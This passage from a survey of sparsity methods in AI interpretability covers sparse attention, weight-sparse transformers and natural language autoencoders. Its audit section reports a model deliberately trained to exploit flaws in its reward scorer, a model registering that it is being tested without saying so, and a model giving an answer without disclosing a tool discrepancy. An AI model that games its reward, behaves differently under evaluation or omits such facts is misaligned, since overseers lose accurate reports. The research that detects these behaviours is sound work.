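| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 200-word review, an entropy of 0.7 corresponds to influence spread evenly over about 41 words. Sparse attention lowered the entropy in five of the six comparisons, but by 0.10 at most, and no model came close to having one word per vector. This mixing may also explain why sparse attention reduces accuracy so little, since a word whose own vector gets no weight can still affect the decision through other vectors.

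Sparse attention identified the important vectors. On IMDb, the rank correlation between the LSTM's attention weights and the vectors' influence on the prediction rose from 0.77 with softmax to 0.98 with sparsemax. The weights' correlation with the influence of the words themselves was much lower and fell from 0.36 to 0.31. In the transformer, it fell from 0.67 to 0.44. When Meister and colleagues varied the degree of sparsity on IMDb, this correlation tended to fall as attention became sparser. On SST, however, the LSTM's correlation between attention and word influence rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

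Another experiment suggests that a network can move information between its vectors. The researchers pushed a model's attention weights away from their original values. Accuracy on IMDb was 76% when they kept the rest of the LSTM fixed, but 90%, as high as the original model's, when they trained a whole new model with the same goal. Meister and colleagues suspect that sparsity has a similar effect, making the network pack information from more words into the few vectors that attention selects.

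They also looked for a small set of words that dominated the final prediction, this time by measuring the entropy of the words' influence on the output. This entropy was quite high in every setting. They write that it increases as attention becomes sparser, but by their own correlations it should decrease. A larger λ in sparsegen means sparser attention, and the correlation between λ and this entropy is negative for both architectures on all three datasets, ranging from −0.41 to −0.94. The published version of the paper has the same mismatch.

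If the signs are correct, sparser attention went with more concentrated influence, though a correlation doesn't measure how large the change was. We can safely conclude that sparse attention did not reduce the decision to a few influential words in these models. These correlations don't support the stronger claim that sparsity spreads influence over more words.

### When people guess the decision

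Treviso and Martins tested whether the words selected by sparse attention help a reader, and came to a more favourable view of the method. They showed people the selected words, in shuffled order, from 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs, and asked them to predict the label. For the sentence pairs, people also saw the second sentence in full. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, with the average number of selected words in brackets.

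| Words shown | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient scores | 73.0 (5) | 76.8 (4) |
| Highest softmax weights | 88.3 (5) | 82.8 (4) |
| Highest sparsemax weights | 87.5 (5) | 80.3 (4) |
| All non-zero sparsemax weights | 86.8 (12.8) | 85.0 (8) |
| HardKuma rationale | 80.8 (24.3) | 87.5 (6.4) |
| Sampled-mask rationale | 75.0 (39.4) | 86.8 (15.2) |

Treviso and Martins conclude that sparse attention is an effective and simpler alternative to rationale models. For film reviews, people did better with the 13 words from sparse attention than with the 24 or 39 from the rationale models, though the methods differ in more than the number of words. For sentence pairs, the rationale models did slightly better, but they also used a stronger classifier.

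Sparsemax compares less favourably with ordinary softmax attention. When shown the same number of words, people did slightly better on both tasks with the words that had the highest softmax weights. Showing every word with a non-zero sparsemax weight helped on sentence pairs, but doubled the number of words shown. The main practical advantage of sparsemax here is that nobody has to choose a cut-off.

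These results are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Someone who sees "boring" and "waste" will guess that a review is negative, whether or not the classifier relied on those words. So the guessing test measures how well a selection communicates the answer, while the influence measures are closer to testing faithfulness. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that the influence measures are also imperfect, because gradients do not give the true importance of a word.

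Researchers still debate whether attention explains a model's decisions, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey since updated to cover work up to 2025. The experiments above also used small models. Meister and colleagues tested a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer, so their figures may not carry over to the pretrained language models to which researchers have since added sparse attention. But the underlying problem is likely to remain, because those models also mix information between tokens layer after layer.

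## Training the model itself to be sparse

Most of the methods covered so far describe a dense model with something simpler, such as a dictionary or a subspace. The description always leaves something out, and researchers must then show that the model computes with the parts in the description. The alternative is to train the model itself to be sparse, so that the units a person reads are the units the model computes with.

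Constraining one part of a network can move the problem elsewhere. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tried a new non-linear function in the feed-forward blocks that multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight. Values of (4, 1, 1) become about (3.64, 0.05, 0.05), so the strongest neuron dominates. With this function, more neurons came to respond to a single concept. But Barez and colleagues explain that the weak values still carried many overlapping features, and a later normalisation step, which rescales each vector, could amplify them again. The methods below use exact zeros, which stay zero after rescaling.

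### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with nearly all their weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights, at most two of them non-zero, with values (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). If the next step changes them to (0.85, −0.3, 0.35, 0.1), the rule leaves (0.85, 0, 0.35, 0). A removed connection can therefore return later. Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the number of non-zero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

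With so few connections, a neuron can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the running sum between layers. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates or neurons. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a block reads, computes or writes. They left one component dense, a table that scores every possible next token given the current one. People can read this table directly, and with it the sparse weights don't need to memorise common token pairs.

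### The smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues tested whether these models were easier to understand by writing 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a block reads or writes one coordinate. The edges are the non-zero weights between nodes.

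The search gives each node a mask of 0 or 1, much as a rationale selector does with words. A node with a mask of 0 is fixed at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training data, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits only because it does less. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Removing only a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

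The figure of 16 probably overstates the sparse model's advantage, because the search removes nodes but the score counts edges. If ten neurons read from ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 edges between them even if only a few matter. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was weaker and less consistent.

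Drori also found that the search can produce circuits the model does not use. On a nonsense task, where the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, about 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. These circuits apparently picked the pronoun that did not match the second name. Drori attributes the problem to the search method, not to weight-sparse training. Replacing removed activations with zero instead of their average may have made it worse.

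### Tracing a circuit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. At the token that opens the string, one neuron in an early feed-forward block detects quotation marks, with a positive value for either kind. Another neuron distinguishes them, with a positive value for double quotes and a negative value for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first value to locate the opening quotation mark and the second to copy its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

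This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to find such a circuit without choosing a task first. They are less optimistic about more complicated circuits. The circuit for counting nested brackets has six main channels with 283 edges, and another 1,217 edges belong to components that the simplified description omits. Interpreting each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers chose tasks that looked simple.

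The bracket circuit is better evidence of understanding because researchers could predict a mistake from it. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

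These circuits depend on tasks that the researchers chose in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from single weights instead. They set a weight to zero, collected the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to pass on new text and apply to at most half of all tokens.

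By this test, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in the OpenAI model were interpretable. In two models that Drori trained with the same architecture, the share was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. Weight sparsity greatly increased the share of interpretable weights, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

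### What the zeros cost, and a bridge to dense models

At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, since training selects from more possible connections. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) later applied the same approach to a model that predicts steps in mathematical proofs and has about 416 million weights, but set at most 90% of them to zero.

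Sparser weights also don't improve every aspect of interpretability. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, which makes them harder to explain than nodes that are either on or off. When Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, the circuit's performance generally suffered less in models with more non-zero weights, although the results were noisy.

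To apply the method to an existing dense model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before each attention module and feed-forward block. Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's own activations. The researchers also ran part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other, and trained the final output to match the dense model's. This encourages the two models to do similar things at each layer, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder only has to reconstruct one set of activations.

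In a test on a four-layer dense model, the researchers changed the sparse model's coordinate for quotation type from "double" to "single" and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A second edit, intended to make the model treat `return True` like `while True`, raised the probability of a colon, but less sharply. These are only two examples, and the researchers picked the coordinates by hand.

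### Sparse attention after training

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continue training a finished model so that fewer tokens exchange information. Like the sparsemax attention in small classifiers, their method produces attention weights of exactly zero, but it lets the model remove any number of a token's connections, including all of them.

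Each attention head gets a gate for every pair of tokens. The gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are the vectors the head already uses to compare tokens, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A closed gate sets the corresponding softmax weight to zero. Training solves the problem

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

by minimising

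expected number of open gates + λ(prediction loss − τ)

while adjusting λ. If the loss is above the target τ, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction. If the loss is below the target, λ falls and training closes more gates. The researchers therefore choose how much performance they are willing to lose and let training find the sparsity, whereas an ordinary penalty fixes the price of a connection and leaves the loss uncertain.

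For GPT-2, the target loss was 3.50, compared with the original 3.48, and only 0.22% of the attention connections remained active. That is fewer than ten connections per head on the 64-token texts used. For OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the target was 2.29, compared with the original 2.25, and 0.44% of the connections remained active. These small increases in loss are equivalent to giving the right token about 2% less probability in GPT-2 and 4% less in OLMo.

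The circuits also became smaller. When the sparse GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, nine attention heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original model. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Most of the simplification thus came from fewer connections within heads.

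Draye and colleagues also studied how features influence one another. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original GPT-2. Because closed connections have no influence, the analysis took minutes instead of hours.

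The method also limits mixing between words, a problem that undermined sparse attention in classifiers, because its gates apply in every layer and a closed gate lets nothing through. But it leaves the feed-forward blocks dense, so their neurons can be as polysemantic as before. The simpler circuits are also those of the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently even if it performed similarly.

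### Eight active neurons per layer

The third approach makes the neurons sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by another language model. Each feed-forward block has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token, using the TopK rule from sparse autoencoders. The block's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, so the model contains its own sparse code.

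The researchers scored the neurons using automatic descriptions, as Cunningham and colleagues did with latents, but here the language model only had to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 neurons. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per block | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
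| Dense model with equal loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense model with equal width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The comparison at equal width shows that extra neurons account for only a small part of the gain. The circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 of the model's 40,960 neurons reproduced 95% of the probability it gave to "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reached the same level, and the median was 12. However, each of these circuits explains a single prediction, while those of Gao and colleagues cover a whole task. The Sparse Transformer's attention also remains dense.

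Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and sparsity levels and fitted a formula for the prediction loss:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per block divided by 256, the length of the activation vector, and K is the number of active neurons. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1%. A model therefore needs to be about 2.3 times as wide to go from 64 active neurons to eight without losing performance. But the table shows that the Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons as an unrestricted dense model to match its loss.

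The formula explains 94% of the variation among these small models, but nobody has checked it on large ones. Adding neurons also brings diminishing returns. Doubling the number of neurons while keeping only eight active left 22.9% of them dead, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

One of the better arguments for building sparsity in comes from the same model, whose true directions are known. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one feed-forward block, using the right number of latents and of active latents. On average, the closest match to a true direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder reached 0.709. So the gap between reconstructing activations and recovering the true directions, which Bal found in toy networks, also appears in a language model, even with the right number of active latents.

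### When a less sparse model is easier to interpret

An experiment in *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that sparser models are easier to understand. The researchers trained small models on TinyStories with gates that let only k neurons or attention units through at a time. Each model had to predict the next word both with and without the gates. After training, the researchers removed the gates, leaving an ordinary transformer.

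The next table covers the version where each layer sets its own gates. "Circuit edges" is the number of connections that an automatic search kept for a task like the earlier one with Alice, Bob and the snack. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Circuit edges | Active SAE latents | Perplexity | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 7.22 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
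| k = 8 | 36 | 5.00 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
| k = 4 | 30 | 4.01 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| k = 2 | 54 | 4.90 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| k = 1 | 36 | 5.33 | 6.58 | 0.70 |

Circuits became smaller, and a sparse autoencoder needed fewer latents to describe an activation. Neurons were also slightly easier to explain in the one gated model that Ferrao and colleagues tested, with an average score of 0.46 instead of 0.41. But the L1 norm rose, and they conclude that specialisation can matter more than overall sparsity.

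The L1 norm is weak evidence that sparsity fell, because it depends on the size of the values as well as how many are nonzero. The values (3, 0, 0, 0) have an L1 norm of 3, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have a norm of 2 although none of them is zero. The gated models may have had larger values rather than more nonzero ones. The paper also describes the norm as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another. The tightest gates did not give the smallest circuits, so more pressure towards sparsity does not always make circuits smaller.

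The result still suggests that where the zeros are matters more than how many there are. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by Leo Gao, the lead author of the weight-sparse study, distinguishes activation sparsity, in which each feature is active only occasionally, from circuit sparsity, in which most features have no connection to most others. Setting most weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity, provided that the model's neurons and coordinates are its features.

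The experiments suggest that each kind of sparsity makes a different part of the model easier to interpret. Limiting the number of active neurons made the Sparse Transformer's neurons much easier to describe, but did not limit the connections between them. Limiting attention gave shorter paths between tokens without constraining the neurons. Gao and colleagues also found that sparser weights made activations sparser, even without extra pressure on the activations. Adding some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but adding too much made it worse.

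### The objection from cost

The main objection is that nobody will build the most capable models this way. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The researchers expect better software to help, but they think this kind of sparsity can never become as efficient as dense computation.

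They accept that the method is unlikely to produce frontier models and propose two other uses. The first is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger dense models. Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models behave alike. Both predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts, and both made the mistake with long lists. But similar errors could come from different mechanisms.

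The second proposal is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model for a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take much less work than explaining everything the model does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also mentions extracting circuits from dense models and more efficient training as ways forward. So far, published bridges connect only small models.

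The other two methods may require less computation. Retraining attention has already worked on a model with 7 billion parameters, using low-rank weight updates instead of changing every weight freely. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their feed-forward blocks for each token, gain 8 to 64 times the width without a matching rise in computation. This suggests that wide, sparse models are computationally practical, but existing mixture-of-experts models choose whole groups of neurons, not the eight most active ones.

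More efficient training would still leave other obstacles. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, perhaps too large to read without automated help. They also acknowledge that such models may solve hard problems in ways that have no simple description.

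## The case against adding a constraint

The methods covered so far all impose sparsity or low rank on the model, its input or a description of the model. Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs such a constraint. One group thinks that a person can already interpret the neurons of an ordinary model. Another thinks that plain sentences summarise an activation better than a short list of numbers does.

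### Neurons and their offshoots

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the AI startup Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. If a network combines features in one neuron only because they rarely occur together, that neuron's meanings should be unrelated, and researchers have to separate them before studying anything else. Cammarata thinks the meanings are usually related. During training, a neuron begins to detect new things close to what it already detects, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

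Part of the case comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that supplied early examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata added later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had a neuron for each kind. Superposition would suggest that the small networks mix unrelated things, but they didn't.

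For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts "poles" instead of neurons. In current language models, a feed-forward neuron's value is usually the product of two readings of the activation, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a pole, and the two poles can respond to different texts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two readable poles, so the 90% estimate doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have a single job.

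Even so, the figures from 2023 were much lower. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but the three figures come from different scoring methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the models.

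The percentages also depend on the activation threshold and on what an auditor counts as one function. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one function if the threshold is high and several related ones if it is low. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide and puts more weight on why different things activate the same neuron.

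### What readable neurons could miss

Defenders of superposition can reply that they would expect to find it in weak activations. In the earlier example with three colours in two dimensions, the direction for red also gave smaller readings for green and blue. An audit that concentrates on strong activations could miss this overlap. Cammarata answers that even the weak activations are usually on related topics, but "related" can be interpreted loosely. The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is convincing because Cammarata watched the neuron develop, and few neurons have been observed this way.

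Readable neurons also don't guarantee that every feature has its own neuron. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found had none, although Cammarata could object that the closest match was a broad neuron in a small network.

The audit's results may also depend on which texts it covers. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that researchers wanted interpretability partly to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that serves one function on ordinary text might serve another on an unusual prompt. The same post summarises a companion study from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised the loss by only 2.9%. These models may therefore already be quite sparse without an added penalty.

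### Circuits made of neurons

Readable neurons can still be a poor way to explain a decision if each decision involves too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether this is true of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers paired each sentence with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural.

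They gave every neuron a credit, equal to the change in its activation between the two sentences multiplied by the effect of a small increase in that activation on the model's preference for the right verb. If a neuron's activation is 3 in one sentence and 1 in the other, and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the preference, its credit is 0.4. They kept the neurons with the most credit, fixed all the others at their average activation, and computed

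(preference with the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the full model − baseline)

where the baseline is the preference with every neuron at its average. If the full model's preference is 5, the circuit's is 4.6 and the baseline is 1, the score is 3.6/4, or 0.9. With about 200 neurons the score was close to 1, and averaging out those neurons instead left almost none of the preference. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller for the same performance.

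Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. The first is that those studies used the output of the feed-forward block, whose coordinates have no special role, instead of the neurons inside it. Switching to the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second is the method of computing credit. The remaining gap closed when the researchers used RelP, which holds the model's non-linear parts fixed at their values for the given sentence. The result therefore supports reading neurons, but not the coordinates of the running sum between layers.

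A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Of the six groups, only "state" had no effect on the top answer to the Dallas question. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

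These circuits are small compared with the model, but they are still hard to read. In the agreement task, reaching a score of 0.8 took about 100,000 connections among the neurons, whereas the string-closing circuit in a weight-sparse transformer had nine connections. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group and describe them. They recommend learning as much as possible from the neurons first and comparing every new sparse-dictionary method with the neurons.

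### Describing an activation in sentences

A sparse code can only describe an activation as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary. It might indicate that "rabbit", "rhyme" and "poem" are all present, but a sentence can add that the poem will end with "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the sparse code with a written description. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns without labels, by compressing activations and rebuilding them.

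It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor can follow the gradient of this error, but the verbalizer can't, because its output consists of separate words. It learns by reinforcement instead. It writes descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a better reconstruction more likely.

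This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the two models could develop a private code, much like the selector and classifier in a rationale model. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts and describe what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. They first trained both models on these descriptions, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. Explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

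The researchers also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

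In another test, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the poem because the edit did not contain the words the model then produced. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

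### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA descriptions referred to that language well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A probe would have helped only if someone had already thought to test for the user's native language.

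The descriptions also sometimes mentioned that the model was being tested when its written output did not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations tried. But the rates are useful mainly for comparison, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per response, and in one test the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's written output did.

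In a more demanding trial, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. This hidden aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, auditors identified the aim 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed individual habits but not the aim behind them.

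The NLA's advantage here is limited. Auditors with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and they did not find significantly more of the odd habits. An NLA raised their success rate when they could search all the training data. When they could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included descriptions of the scoring flaws, searching worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activation.

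### Fluent but false

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of the carrot poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual statements. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also stresses that a low reconstruction error does not require an accurate account of what the model is thinking.

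A reader can check a false quotation against the text, but can't check a statement about the model's plans that way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something that the activation doesn't contain. For example, given only "carrot" and "rhyme", it could guess "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. They also accept that SAEs and probes presumably have less capacity to add unsupported content, because they perform simple operations. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and testing these by other means.

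The compute required is a further limit. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to break a whole network down into readable parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that DeepMind's team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks. They think near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach and that interpretability's practical successes have come from very incomplete understanding. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, reports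 that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

For much of 2024, the team measured its progress on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but could not say what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. It learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, where they often disappointed. The team now gives SAE research a lower priority, but still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For a known property, it recommends building a labelled dataset.

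Some readers objected that this approach discourages basic science. One commenter argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and say some researchers should pursue it, but they think too many already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging methods by practical results will crowd out understanding. It says NLAs fail on both counts, since they don't reveal a mechanism and may invent the thoughts they are supposed to monitor.

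Anthropic's explanation came a year later and gives more weight to immediate needs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company needs interpretability now to investigate its models' misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

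Anthropic still uses sparse methods. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents a new variant. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 also used sparse features to check an NLA. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Tracing how sparse features influenced the output supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.

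## Do people understand sparser explanations better?

Lei and colleagues assumed that a short rationale is easy to understand, and much of the later work on sparsity makes a similar assumption. Experiments with people support this assumption for some tasks and contradict it for others.

### A tenth of a film review

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, built a model that keeps a chosen share of a text as the rationale. They took 100 film reviews that the model classified correctly and extracted five rationales from each, ranging from 10% to 50% of the words. As a control, they selected random words of the same total length, also favouring continuous phrases. Crowd workers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. None of the 110 workers saw the same review twice, since they could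 otherwise have pieced it together.

With 10% of the words, people were right 61% of the time using the model's rationales and 63% using random words. There was no sign that the rationales were better, though a two-point gap doesn't show that they were worse. The paper's significance test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. Longer rationales did better. The table gives people's F1 scores for each kind of review.

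| Words shown | Negative, rationale | Negative, random | Positive, rationale | Positive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the gains begin to level off at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier studies on the same reviews kept 10–30%. They also show how a short rationale can mislead, since a model that picks words one at a time might keep "life-affirming" and drop the "not" before it.

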